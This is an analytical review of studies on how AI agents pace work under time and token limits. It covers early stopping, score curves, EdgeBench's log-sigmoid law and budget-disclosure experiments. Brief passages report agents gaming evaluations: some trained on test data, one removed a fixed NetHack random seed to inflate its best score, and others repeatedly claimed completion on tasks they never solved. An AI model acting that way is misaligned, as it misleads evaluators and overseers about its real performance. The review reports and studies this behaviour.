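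In the 124 runs that ended early, the agent stopped by itself, often with much of the work left. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 averaged only 0.11 in such runs, while its successor for coding, Kimi K2.7 Code, averaged 0.51. In 14 runs, the agent stopped with a score of at least 0.75 but below the threshold. Seven models did this on the same legal task, scoring 0.80 to 0.87 with about 20 minutes left.

In those seven cases, the agents probably believed they had finished, because the tests they failed were hidden from them. They are unlikely to have stopped because they lost track of time. A message that 20 minutes remained would help only if it led them to recheck their work and they could find the remaining errors.

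### When the agent can't stop early

In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) extended the time limit to three hours, expanded the set to 77 tasks and graded each run every 30 minutes. When an agent claims to have finished, the scaffold now checks the work and resumes the run if the work fails, which shows what happens after a mistaken claim.

Some agents first claimed completion within minutes, at a median of 7 minutes for GPT-6 Astra and 8 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. On tasks they never solved, Astra claimed completion 24 times on average, Sol 17 times, and MiniMax M3 58 times. Others, including Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, often waited between one and a half and two and a half hours before their first claim and made far fewer claims.

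Agents claim to be done more often than they think they are. After a claim is rejected, an agent can use the next one to test its work without penalty. The time of the first claim is better evidence of when an agent thinks it is done, because none of its claims have been rejected yet.

Agents could not stop early with a failed solution, so most runs used all of their time. Of the 1,135 runs with a complete record, 800 failed after the full three hours. The median successful run took 57 minutes, and 42% of the solutions came after the first hour. Across all runs, the average score rose from 0.29 at 30 minutes to 0.43 at the end.

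This is some of the best evidence that agents stop too soon, but it has two weaknesses. First, an agent whose claim is rejected gets more time and also learns that its work contains an error, which it wouldn't learn from being told only that two hours remained. Second, the gains differed a lot between models. GPT-6 Astra found 34 of its 36 solutions within the first hour, with a median of 24 minutes, while the median for DeepSeek V4 Pro was 141 minutes. On the 47 tasks from the older part of the set, Astra's average score rose only from 0.53 at one hour to 0.56 at three, and Sol's from 0.53 to 0.58.

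Continuing to work can also lower the score. In 65 runs, the final score was more than 0.05 below the score at 30 or 60 minutes, and 54 of these runs lasted until the time limit. Most were games or puzzles, where a later move can spoil a good position. But 267 of 693 runs gained more than 0.05 after 30 minutes, so for most tasks extra time was much more likely to help than to hurt.

Models took different numbers of steps in the same amount of time. The agents spent between 48% and 76% of each run waiting for the model to respond. Tencent's newer model, hy4, took 141 seconds per step and completed fewer than 80 steps in three hours, while MiniMax M3 took 23 seconds per step. But hy4 needed a median of 58 steps to solve a task, compared with 218 for MiniMax M3. An agent told it has one hour left would need to know its own speed to work out how many more steps it can take.

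Spending also rose each hour. The first hour accounted for 18% of the estimated total, the second for 31% and the third for 51%, because each call to the model resends the whole growing history. Li and colleagues estimate that a solution found in the third hour cost about $708, compared with $90 in the first. They did not subtract the discounts that providers give for repeated text, so the real gap is probably smaller. A timer would mislead an agent with a budget in dollars, because only about half of the money would be spent after two-thirds of the time.

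### Why longer runs may go with higher scores

Rank and colleagues found that longer runs score higher. This could be because more time produces better models, or because stronger agents have more ideas worth trying, so they work for longer and would score higher at any run length. If the second explanation is right, making a weak agent work for ten hours would mostly add cost.

The relation between time and score also depends on whether a task has an end. In PostTrainBench, an agent can always try to improve its model, so continuing to work can keep raising its score. In Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, a run ends when the agent solves the task. Grok 4.5, the best model in the 90-minute version, averaged 74.9 minutes per task, less than most of the others, but the weakest, Grok 4.20, had the shortest average at 69.5 minutes. Runs in that benchmark are short either because the agent succeeds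 quickly or because it gives up, so average time alone isn't enough to distinguish the two.

Run length is also a poor measure of useful work. In the Opus 4.5 run, the job that timed out took about 61% of the total time, and the record contains no evidence that the agent used its output. The agent spent under four hours on work that led to its final model, although its run length makes it look like one of the more persistent agents.

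Frequent timer checks may not be what causes higher scores. Opus 4.5 checked the timer regularly and scored 17.1%, while Sonnet 4.5, which had the same scaffold and could also use the timer, stopped within two to three hours and scored 9.9%. But Opus 4.5 is also more capable in other respects, and GPT-5.2 Codex scored 17.2% even though it too stopped within two to three hours. The difference between its score and Opus 4.5's is within the variation between runs. Checking the timer may just be a habit of careful agents. Agents that work for longer also have more opportunities to check, and an agent whose job has just timed out has a particular reason to, so frequent checks could accompany either good or bad runs.

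Some differences in PostTrainBench scores come from penalties for training on test material, not from how agents use their time. The judge flagged 12 of Opus 4.6's 84 runs for this, and these runs received the base model's score. GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on test data from the function-calling test, where agents make their largest gains. Such penalties can change an agent's average score more than an extra hour of work would.

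## Score curves over time limits and what disclosure does to them

Comparing agents that stopped at different times can't show how much an extra hour improves the score, because stronger agents may also work longer. A score curve avoids this problem by plotting one agent's score against the time it had. Researchers draw these curves in two ways, which can give different results even for the same agent on the same task.

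### Two ways to draw the curve

To make a snapshot curve, the evaluator copies the agent's work at intervals during one long run, perhaps every half hour, and grades each copy without showing the agent the result. To make a separate-limit curve, the evaluator runs the agent several times, each with a different time limit, and grades the final work from each run.

Suppose an agent has eight hours to fine-tune a model that starts at 8 points. It collects data for an hour, trains for five hours, then evaluates and makes corrections, and ends with 30 points. Two hours in, its training job is a fifth done and it has nothing to submit. If the same agent knows that it has only two hours, it trains for 45 minutes on a small part of the data and ends with 15 points. With illustrative numbers, the curves look like this:

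| Time | Snapshot of the eight-hour run | Separate run with this limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 8 | 15 |
| 4 hours | 8 | 22 |
| 8 hours | 30 | 30 |

The snapshot curve suggests that the agent achieves nothing for four hours and then makes a breakthrough, while the separate-limit curve suggests steady progress. Both are accurate, but only the separate-limit curve shows how well the agent would do if it had two hours.

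Let S(t | L) be the average score at time t when the agent knows its limit is L. The snapshot curve is S(t | 8) and the separate-limit curve is S(t | t), and they meet at eight hours. For an agent that plans perfectly, S(t | t) can't be lower than S(t | 8), because an agent with a two-hour limit could always copy what the eight-hour agent does in its first two hours. A real agent's S(t | t) may be lower if it rushes, or if it stops early even under a shorter limit, as the Claude models did in OWE-Bench.

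If the agent has no information about its limit, its first two hours go the same way, apart from chance, whether the evaluator plans to stop it after two hours or eight, so the two curves coincide. A gap between them is therefore one way to measure the effect of budget disclosure, because it shows how much the agent adapts its work to the limit it knows about.

The Opus 4.5 run on HumanEval shows how large the gap could be. Its first training job timed out about six hours in, so a snapshot at five hours would probably have scored close to zero. An agent with a five-hour limit would have had good reason to start with a smaller job.

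Scoring an agent at one, two, four and eight hours takes 15 hours with separate runs but eight hours with snapshots of a single run. Snapshots are also less noisy, because a lucky choice of data at the start raises every later score and so mostly cancels out when evaluators compare hour four with hour eight. With separate runs, such luck affects each point independently.

### RE-Bench and the best of many attempts

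METR, which measures what AI agents can do, met a related problem with RE-Bench, its suite of open-ended research-engineering tasks. In joelbkr's *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, METR staff recall thinking the tasks were far too hard for models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, and expecting scores to level off soon as the models made more attempts. Early data suggested a slight levelling between 12 and 20 attempts, but with more data the best score kept rising.

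The score curves for single attempts, by contrast, typically flattened when METR plotted score against the logarithm of time. On that scale, a straight line means that each doubling of time adds the same number of points.

The benefit of repeated attempts follows from simple probability. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

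1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each independent attempt has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, for five attempts and 89% for ten. When attempts take two hours each, a single ten-hour attempt would need to succeed more than about 67% of the time to do better than five two-hour attempts.

The formula applies to one task at a time. If an agent has a 40% chance on half of the tasks and no chance on the rest, it also averages 20% on its first attempt, but five attempts raise the average only to 46%. On tasks with a graded score, each extra attempt adds less. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of five is on average about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of twenty about 1.9.

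Best-of-k also needs a score that the agent or its scaffold can see. If each attempt succeeds 20% of the time, an agent that picks at random among five attempts does no better than trying once. If it can recognise a successful attempt three times in four, it succeeds about half the time. RE-Bench tasks usually have a score that the agent can see during the run, and joelbkr points out that a scaffold could therefore run short attempts one after another and keep the best. The score from a single attempt thus flattened because of how the agent used a long run, and the same hours could have produced a higher score.

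In this scheme the scaffold tracks the time, so the model doesn't need a time-remaining signal. An agent could also restart itself within one long run, but then it would have to know its time limit and estimate how many attempts would fit.

### PostTrainBench under different limits

Rank and colleagues varied the time limit in PostTrainBench, so each point on the resulting score curve comes from runs given that limit. The prompt states each run's limit, so an agent given one hour would have known its limit from the start and could check the timer.

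With a one-hour limit, agents scored about 10–12%, compared with 7.5% for the untrained base models. Scores rose steadily with longer limits, but Opus 4.5 levelled off at about five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving up to ten. At ten hours, Opus 4.5 scored 17.1% and GPT-5.1 Codex Max 19.7%. The first hour therefore added roughly 2.5 to 4.5 points, and the next nine added roughly 5 to 10.

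The GPT-5.1 Codex Max result is puzzling, because its runs averaged only about four hours under the ten-hour limit. Raising the limit from five hours to ten should help only those runs that would otherwise have hit the five-hour limit. There are at least three possible explanations:

- A few long runs gained enough to raise the average.
- The agent planned more ambitious work because it had read a larger number, even though it still stopped early.
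- The difference was partly chance, since the benchmark average varied by about 2.5 points (one standard deviation) between repeated runs at ten hours.

The second explanation would be an effect of disclosure. Testing it would require runs with the same limits in which the agents don't know how long they have, and Rank and colleagues report no such runs.

The plateau for Opus 4.5 is also uncertain. Its average varied by 4.5 points between repeated runs at ten hours. If the five-hour limit had three runs and similar variation, the standard error of the difference between the two limits would be about 3.7 points. An improvement would have to exceed about seven points to be clearly distinguishable from run-to-run variation, and the model's total gain over the base models was 9.6 points. The evidence is therefore consistent with a plateau, a moderate gain or a moderate loss.

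The 20-hour runs that Rank and colleagues abandoned show a limitation of this method. Once agents stop on their own before ten hours, a higher time limit may change what they plan, but it no longer leads them to do more work.

### EdgeBench and a proposed law

*EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) draws snapshot curves from much longer runs. The benchmark has 134 tasks in science, software, optimisation, professional work, formal mathematics and games. Human experts spent an average of 57 hours per task on those with recorded times. Five models each worked on every task three times, for 12 hours per run.

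An agent in EdgeBench works in one environment and submits its work to a grader in another. The grader returns feedback such as a score or a list of failed tests. The software also grades the agent's files at fixed intervals and hides these results from the agent. The curves plot the best score so far, so they cannot fall, but in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 a bad late move could lower the score.

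It is unclear how much EdgeBench agents knew about time. Zhu and colleagues describe feedback on the quality of the work but mention no timer or countdown in the software. The agents may still have read the 12-hour limit in their instructions or checked a clock. To prevent early stopping, EdgeBench uses a stop hook that keeps the run going when an agent tries to finish. The software also resumes runs that crash.

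These are the average scores over all 134 tasks:

| Time | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | GLM-5.1 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 39.0 | 36.8 | 29.7 | 26.0 | 23.3 |
| 4 hours | 45.7 | 42.1 | 34.0 | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| 6 hours | 48.1 | 44.5 | 36.5 | 32.9 | 29.0 |
| 8 hours | 49.8 | 46.3 | 38.0 | 34.9 | 29.9 |
| 10 hours | 50.9 | 47.6 | 38.9 | 36.5 | 30.9 |
| 12 hours | 51.3 | 48.4 | 39.3 | 37.4 | 31.0 |

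Every model had reached at least 69% of its final score after two hours. Later doublings of time added less. Opus 4.8 gained 6.7 points between two and four hours, 4.1 between four and eight, and 3.2 between six and twelve.

Zhu and colleagues propose that such averages follow a log-sigmoid law, an S-shaped curve on a log-time scale:

S(t) = Sₘₐₓ / (1 + (tₘᵢ𝒹 / t)^β)

Sₘₐₓ is the ceiling the score approaches, tₘᵢ𝒹 is the time at which it reaches half of that ceiling, and β sets how steeply the score rises. Solving the formula for Opus 4.8's scores at 2, 4 and 12 hours gives a ceiling of about 54.3, a midpoint of about 50 minutes and a β of about 1.06. The curve passes within 0.3 points of the other three scores. It predicts a score of about 52.8 at 24 hours, about 1.5 points higher than at 12 hours.

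The theory behind the law treats a task as a network of small units of score, such as passed tests or proved lemmas. Each unit that the agent completes makes related units easier to reach. If x is the share of the reachable score that the agent has so far, the law is equivalent to:

dx / d(ln t) = β x (1 − x)

Progress is slow at the start, when the agent has little to build on, fastest halfway, and slow again near the end, when little remains. The theory uses the logarithm of time because it assumes that each step up in difficulty multiplies the searching needed. It also assumes that completed units help the remaining ones fairly evenly and that tasks have similar midpoints and speeds. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the law can fail where these assumptions don't hold, for example on tasks with a bottleneck.

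The log-sigmoid fits very closely, with an average R² of 0.998 (where 1 is perfect). But averaging 134 curves that can only rise produces a smooth curve that several S-shaped formulas with three adjustable numbers can follow, so the close fit is weaker evidence for the log-sigmoid than it may seem. On a typical measure of error, the log-sigmoid missed by 0.390 points and three other S-curves missed by 0.398 to 0.404. Zhu and colleagues prefer the log-sigmoid partly for its theory and accept that the data don't rule out every alternative. Other formulas could imply a different ceiling, so the prediction for 24 hours is less certain than the fit suggests.

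A straight line on the log-time scale did much worse, with an error of 0.717, although it has one fewer adjustable parameter. This is fairly good evidence that the average curve bends.

Zhu and colleagues also fitted the law to the first 6.5 hours of the 12-hour run and predicted the rest to within one point. This is a better test than the overall fit, but Opus 4.8 gained only about three points after the sixth hour, so even a crude forecast would have come close. They also ran 80 tasks for 28 hours with four models, and 18 tasks for 72 hours with two. The law still fitted these runs, with an R² of at least 0.993.

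Individual runs are much less regular. In one 12-hour run, GPT-5.5 had to reconstruct a gravitational-wave signal from detector data. Its first valid submission scored 42.8, and its best score rose to about 50 after an hour and 52.3 by the fourth hour. It then calibrated its model of the colliding objects, which raised the score to 59.7 within an hour, and it finished at 67.0. Only 27 of its 224 submissions raised the best score by at least 0.1 points. Snapshots suit this agent because it submitted something that worked right away, but they would work much less well for an agent that trains a single large model for six hours.

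### One long run against several short ones

A best-so-far curve can rise through luck alone. While developing EdgeBench, Zhu and colleagues found an agent exploiting this in the game NetHack. The agent removed a fixed random seed, which made its scores vary more and raised its chance of one exceptional game. Over 311 submissions, its best score was 1,501 and its average was 484. The researchers revised or excluded the tasks where they found such problems.

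To measure how much of the rise comes from learning, Zhu and colleagues gave Opus 4.8 the same 12 hours on 17 tasks in two ways. In one, the agent worked continuously and kept its files and feedback. In the other, it made six two-hour attempts from scratch, and the researchers kept the best. They estimated the score after k attempts by averaging the best score from every possible set of k attempts (15 pairs when k is 2), which reduces the influence of one lucky attempt.

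The continuous run scored 43.0, while the best of the six attempts scored 36.1. This suggests that Opus 4.8 built on its earlier work rather than just sampling repeatedly. In RE-Bench, much older models had seemed to gain less from a long run in a single attempt. Better models may not fully explain this difference, because the experiments also differ in their tasks, feedback and use of a stop hook.

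Disclosure could account for some of the 6.9-point gap. If the agents in the short attempts didn't know they had two hours, they may have planned for more time and been cut off partway through, and disclosing the limit might have raised the restarts' score. At two hours, the experiment also compares the start of a long run with a complete short run. This tests whether the snapshot and separate-limit methods agree, but we can learn about disclosure from it only if the agents knew their limits.

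### What METR's staff disagree about

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from plateaus like these. joelbkr argues that many benchmarks understate what models can do because they don't allow "adequate" labour. joelbkr defines adequate labour as letting the model spend tokens until its performance plateaus or, if cost matters, until it has spent more than a person would on the same task.

The essay's examples include PostTrainBench, where many agents stop early. Even a full ten-hour run costs orders of magnitude less than the official trained versions used as the human comparison. On OpenAI's PaperBench, where agents replicate 20 machine-learning papers, people with PhDs scored about twice as high as the best agent but had four times as long. WeirdML has 19 unusual machine-learning problems. Each might take a person a few hours, worth hundreds of dollars, while the agents spend at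 most a few dollars per run.

These comparisons show that the agents had fewer resources than people, but not how much higher the agents would score with more. For PaperBench and WeirdML, joelbkr gives an expectation about newer models but reports no new runs. METR's staff also say there that they don't yet know at what point more tokens stop helping. They expect the largest benefits in large software projects that split into parts and in experiments with many options that each take few resources to try.

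METR had earlier taken a plateau as a reason to keep budgets small. On HCAST, its set of software tasks, it gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet two million tokens, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini reportedly had 16 million. When a reader asked whether the smaller budget had held Claude back, a METR staff member replied that METR had chosen two million as high enough not to limit performance, because agents' performance levelled off quite early. The staff member mostly didn't expect a larger budget to help much, but said the choice might be out of date and that a colleague was revisiting it.

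The two positions are closer than they seem, because the reply concerned models from early 2025, and joelbkr accepts that the best models at PaperBench's release in April 2025 levelled off after a few hours. EdgeBench also suggests that a time limit can go out of date quickly. On 18 tasks where models began with similar scores, the best models' score gain over two hours grew about eightfold between September 2025 and April 2026.

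The more important disagreement is about what a plateau means. The reader wondered whether Claude submitted its answers well before the limit. If so, METR would be right that the limit wasn't a bottleneck, since raising it would change nothing, but the agent might still have scored higher by working longer. The definition of adequate labour is ambiguous in the same way, because an agent's score also stops rising when the agent stops working.

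### How much of a plateau could be early stopping

Early stopping can produce a plateau even if every hour of work is equally valuable. Suppose an agent gains two points for each hour it works. In half of its runs it stops by itself after three hours, and in the other half after eight:

| Time limit | Average hours worked | Points gained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 | 2 |
| 3 hours | 3 | 6 |
| 5 hours | 4 | 8 |
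| 10 hours | 5.5 | 11 |
| 20 hours | 5.5 | 11 |

The score curve bends after a time limit of three hours and is flat from eight, although the eighth hour of work was as productive as the first. The curve can flatten far sooner on short tasks. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko measured median natural runtimes of 6 to 13 minutes, so a one-hour limit would make little difference to most such runs.

EdgeBench's score curves flatten even with a stop hook, so early stopping isn't the only cause of plateaus. But a stop hook doesn't ensure that the agent does anything useful, so agents that believe they have finished may contribute to the flattening. Two other methods of keeping agents at work gave modest gains on 14 tasks. The first asked the agent to set itself a goal and mark it complete only after checking the result. The second repeatedly started the agent afresh on the same files, with notes on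 its progress. GPT-5.5 averaged 42.6 with the standard set-up, 43.1 with the first method and 43.4 with the second. GPT-5.4 averaged 26.1, 31.8 and 27.6 respectively, though some of its averages include tasks with only one or two valid runs.

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether agents' scores level off because the agents lose track of earlier work. On 42 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 5.8 points higher at two hours with a context window of a million tokens than with 200,000, and 4.4 points higher at 12 hours. If forgetting caused the levelling off, the difference should have grown with time, so a small context window probably isn't the cause. Service failures may matter more for some models. GPT-5.4 had many more interruptions than GPT-5.5, especially after six hours, so its scores may have flattened late partly because it couldn't work for some of that time.

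Even agents that keep working gain slowly in the later hours. On the curve fitted above, Opus 4.8's score rises by about 7% between hours five and ten. If Opus 4.5 improved at that rate on PostTrainBench, its score would rise by a little over one point. Given the variation between runs that Rank and colleagues report, detecting that gain by comparing separate time limits would take about 110 passes through the benchmark at each limit. At their prices, the ten-hour passes alone would cost roughly $140,000.

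A cheaper experiment would grade hidden snapshots throughout a ten-hour run and record when the agent first tries to stop. At that point, the software would send the agent back to work with a message that gives only the time left. The message must not reveal whether the work is correct, which the rejections in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 did. Comparing the score at the first attempt to stop with the score at the end of the same run directly measures what the agent would have lost by stopping early, and avoids most of the noise between runs.

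If a longer time limit doesn't raise the score, running several short attempts with the same total hours would help explain why. If the agent gains nothing after it first tries to stop, but the best short attempt scores higher, it would have done better to start again than to continue. If neither continuing nor starting again helps, the plateau is more likely to reflect the agent's ability at that task.

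## Experiments that show or hide the remaining budget

The most direct test of a time-remaining signal is to run the same agent on the same tasks with and without it. Researchers have mostly done this on short tasks, such as answering a question from the web, repairing a small program or negotiating a contract. Some of their signals contain only a number, and others also include advice on how to respond to it. When a signal includes both, it is hard to tell which one caused a gain.

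### Budget Tracker

Budget Tracker, from Liu, Wang and colleagues, is a plug-in for agents that search the web. The agent has one tool that returns search results and another that reads a web page. After every tool response, the plug-in adds a line showing how many searches and page visits the agent has used and how many remain. Agents could use each tool up to 100 times per question, and a run ended when the agent answered or used up either allowance.

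The researchers tested three models on BrowseComp (1,266 questions that require persistent searching), a Chinese counterpart with 289 questions, and HLE-Search (200 questions from a very hard general exam). These are the accuracies without and with the tracker, averaged over three runs:

| Model | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | HLE-Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.6% → 14.6% | 31.5% → 32.9% | 20.5% → 21.8% |
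| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.7% → 10.7% | 26.5% → 28.7% | 14.7% → 17.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.2% → 14.0% | 29.1% → 31.1% | 20.5% → 23.0% |

The gains range from 1.0 to 2.6 points, and the reported spread between runs ranges from 0.2 to 2.3 points. If those spreads are standard deviations, only three of the nine gains exceed three standard errors, and the gain for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp is about two standard errors, which is weak evidence from three runs. Still, the tracker probably helps a little, because all nine gains are positive. That would happen about once in 512 times if the tracker had no effect and the comparisons were independent.

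Liu, Wang and colleagues also compared costs. On BrowseComp, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 12.8% with the tracker and 10 uses of each tool, about the same as its 12.6% without the tracker and 100 uses. The agent with the tracker made 40% fewer searches and cost 31% less. The saving was much smaller than the tenfold cut in the budget because the agent without the tracker made only about 14 searches per question even when it could make 100. When both had 10 uses of each tool, the agent without the tracker scored 10.3% at 5.2 cents per question, and the agent with it scored 12.8% at 6.8 cents. Some of that gain may come from doing more work, since the agent with the tracker read nearly twice as many pages.

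The tracker helped much more in a coding test where the limit was tight. Gemini 3 Flash had to fix 500 issues from real software projects (SWE-bench Verified) with at most 50 tool calls per issue. It resolved 36.8% without the tracker and 55.4% with it, making about 46 calls in both cases. Without the tracker, it resolved 53.2% when the limit was 60 calls, so the tracker helped slightly more than ten extra calls did. With a limit of 70, the gain from the tracker shrank to 7 points. On retail customer-service tasks, the tracker added 7.7 points with a limit of 10 calls and 2.4 points with a limit of 30.

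This pattern fits the idea that a signal helps most when the budget limits what the agent can do. The ordinary coding agent used 46 of its 50 calls on average, so the limit probably stopped many runs before they finished. If the agent didn't know about the limit, a single sentence stating it at the start might have produced much of the gain. The coding result also comes from only one model.

### Information and advice

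The tracker's opening instructions also include advice for four budget levels. With at least 70% left, the agent should send three to five varied queries at once and open up to three pages. Between 30% and 70%, it should narrow its queries, and between 10% and 30% it should send one focused query at a time. Below 10%, it should avoid the depleted tool. The agent should also justify each tool choice by the remaining budget, and the status line includes a reminder to make the best use of what is left.

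With a budget of 100 uses, the count may have given most agents very little information. After 14 searches, an agent still has 86% left, so it is still at the highest level. If agents with the tracker searched about as much as ordinary ones, most of them were advised to explore broadly the whole time, and a fixed sentence with that advice might have produced the same gain. With a budget of 10, an agent that sends four queries at once drops to the second level immediately, so the count has more influence.

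To separate these effects, let S₀₀ be the average score with neither information nor advice, S₁₀ the score with information only, S₀₁ with advice only, and S₁₁ with both. Liu, Wang and colleagues measured S₁₁ − S₀₀. The effect of information is S₁₀ − S₀₀ for agents without advice and S₁₁ − S₀₁ for agents with it. These two effects can differ, because advice about what to do when less than 30% of the budget remains is useless to an agent that doesn't know how much it has left.

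None of their ablations (tests that remove one component at a time) measures S₁₀ or S₀₁. They removed the planning and verification parts of BATS, a larger system they built around the tracker, but not the tracker's advice or its counts. In another experiment, whenever an agent tried to answer, it received a reminder that it still had budget and should search more. The reminder helped agents without the tracker up to a point, and agents with the tracker kept improving beyond it. So the tracker does more than a generic reminder, but its extra benefit could come from either the counts or the advice.

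### A placebo for the budget sentence

Adding any sentence to a prompt can change how a model behaves. Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, controlled for this with a placebo, an irrelevant sentence about as long as the budget sentence. In it, they told the agent that its task was one of a batch of automated evaluations.

Their main experiment used a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 coding model and 136 small Python programs with bugs. On each turn, the model submits a complete repaired program and learns how many hidden tests it passed. The cap was 1,532 tokens, twice the estimated cost of a first attempt, and counted the full prompt on every call. Each condition had 544 runs, four per program:

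| Condition | Enforced cap | Added sentence | Programs repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No | None | 73.5% |
| Stated budget only | No | The budget | 76.5% |
| Silent cap | Yes | None | 53.5% |
| Placebo | Yes | Irrelevant | 60.7% |
| Disclosed cap | Yes | The budget | 57.9% |

The runs without an enforced cap still had a hidden safety limit of 40,000 tokens.

Disclosure did 4.4 points better than the silent cap, but the placebo, an irrelevant sentence, did 7.2 points better (95% interval 4.0 to 10.5). Disclosure was therefore 2.8 points worse than the placebo (interval −6.2 to +0.7), and 4.2 points worse with a tighter cap. Without the placebo, the researchers would probably have concluded that telling agents their budget helps.

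They also tested a countdown after every turn, advice to plan the work, and a warning that exceeding the budget ends the attempt. None came close to a 10-point gain, the smallest effect they had decided in advance to treat as important. That threshold is high compared with the Budget Tracker's gains on search questions, which were all below 3 points. For the one-time budget sentence, though, the interval makes even a 2-point gain unlikely.

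The stated budget seems to have had little effect on how many tokens the model used. When Nabi and colleagues stated the cap but didn't enforce it, the model used 9,281 tokens per run on average, six times the stated amount. Without the sentence stating the budget, it used 10,088.

This is a poor test of pacing, because the task leaves little for the agent to decide. A run succeeds if any submitted program passes all the tests, so the agent has no reason to hold back a reserve or protect earlier work. It also can't choose a smaller experiment, so even an ideal agent would gain little from a countdown. Nabi and colleagues had planned to test a frontier model on larger software projects but didn't have the money. They also used only one placebo sentence, and a different irrelevant sentence might have had a different effect.

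An irrelevant sentence had a larger effect here than the whole tracker had on search questions. Such an effect would less plausibly explain the 18.6-point gain on SWE-bench Verified, where the agent has to divide 50 calls between reading code, editing it and testing.

### Negotiating against a clock

*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* comes closer to isolating the effect of the number, because its basic countdown has no advice attached. Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar had two copies of a model, one as a hiring manager and the other as a job candidate, bargain over seven terms, including salary and location. Each had a secret table showing how many points each outcome was worth. On each turn, an agent could accept the latest offer, make a new one or walk away. The software deducted time for each message as if it were spoken at 150 words per minute,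 and the agents knew this.

With OpenAI's GPT-5.1-chat-latest, 12 of 300 negotiations ended in a deal when the agents knew only the total time, and 97 of 300 did when they also had a countdown. The countdown raised the share of negotiations ending in a deal from 0% to 8% with a 240-second limit and from 11% to 56% with a 360-second limit. The value of the offers barely changed, so the countdown mainly made agents more willing to accept them in time.

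The same model made a deal in 98% to 100% of negotiations when the limit was five to nine messages rather than a number of seconds. The timed negotiations without a countdown averaged 6.7 messages, so the agents had enough turns to agree. These results suggest that the agents could negotiate but failed to act on elapsed time, which they can't perceive directly, although they can count the messages in a transcript. The comparison isn't exact, because agents with a turn limit also don't have to weigh a longer message against the time it uses.

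In another test, without the speaking delay, the countdown helped only at intermediate time limits. At 15 seconds, the model almost never reached a deal, with or without the countdown. At 30 seconds, the countdown raised the share of deals from 1% to 84%. At two minutes or more, the model reached a deal nearly every time, even without the countdown.

The countdown might have worked simply by repeating that there was a deadline. The share of deals among agents that were only reminded of the total at every turn shows how much repetition explains:

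| Time information | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1-chat-latest | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total stated once | 40.0% | 2.3% | 19.0% |
| Total repeated every turn | 47.3% | 6.7% | 16.3% |
| Seconds left every turn | 68.0% | 23.0% | 28.0% |

Repetition accounts for about a quarter of the countdown's gain for GPT-4.1, about a fifth for GPT-5.1-chat-latest and none for GPT-5-mini. This is the best evidence among these experiments that showing the remaining time itself helps.

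Agents made more deals when they were repeatedly told that the deadline was approaching and that they should act with urgency than when they saw a countdown, even though the message didn't say how much time was left. So they needed a push to settle, but it didn't have to be a countdown. The instruction was easy to follow because an agent can secure a result by accepting a reasonable offer in one message. A research agent given the same instruction from the first hour would probably launch experiments that are too small.

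Telling agents to calculate the time themselves, by counting the words exchanged so far and dividing by the speaking rate, gave mixed results. GPT-5.1-chat-latest reached deals 35.7% of the time this way, compared with 23.7% with the countdown and 1.7% with neither. GPT-4.1 improved less than with the countdown, and GPT-5-mini did slightly worse than with no help. This method wouldn't work in a research run, where most of the time passes during training jobs, with no words to count.

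The countdown's benefit varied a lot between models and was statistically significant in five of the ten model configurations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never made a deal with or without the countdown, so its results provide little evidence about the countdown's effect. In a second, harder negotiation, the countdown raised the deal rate from 0% to 3–5% at the longer time limits.

### Timestamps and stale information

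An agent may also fail to use the time given in its prompt. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar et al., 2025) tests this with TicToc, a set of 1,864 conversations in which an agent has already looked something up and the user asks a follow-up question. The agent has to decide whether to look again or rely on its earlier result. After three hours, for example, it should look up a share price again but can reuse a planet's radius.

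The researchers gave each conversation three versions with different gaps before the last question, from seconds to months depending on the topic. At least five people judged each version, and the researchers kept the 3,016 cases where the judgement was clear. They scored models by:

alignment = ½ × (share of "look again" cases where the model looks again + share of "answer directly" cases where it answers directly)

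A model that always looks again gets the first group right and the second wrong, so it scores 50%, the same as guessing.

The best of 18 models scored just over 55% without timestamps, and none scored above 65% with a timestamp on every message. Timestamps made most models look things up more often whether the information was out of date or not, so the models became more cautious but not much better at telling the difference. They also looked things up more often in longer conversations, which suggests that they used the number of turns to roughly estimate how much time had passed.

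When the researchers stated the elapsed time directly, so that models didn't have to subtract, most didn't improve, and the rest improved by no more than 4 points. Models rarely considered the time. The Qwen3 models' written reasoning contained a timestamp in fewer than 4% of cases.

A general reminder to be aware of elapsed time had almost no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini substantially but did little for most other models. Training on the human judgements improved every model Cheng and colleagues tried it on.

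These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The test also measures agreement with people's preferences rather than whether looking again led to a better answer. Still, research agents also get much of their information about time from timestamps in logs. An agent could have the times in its transcript and still launch a job that can't finish in time.

### Research runs that last hours

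No published experiment appears to change only the time-remaining display in machine-learning research runs lasting several hours. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko varied how long they asked agents to work, and all their agents could check a clock. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) gives every model its total and remaining budget, so its comparisons can measure the effect of training but not the effect of the display.

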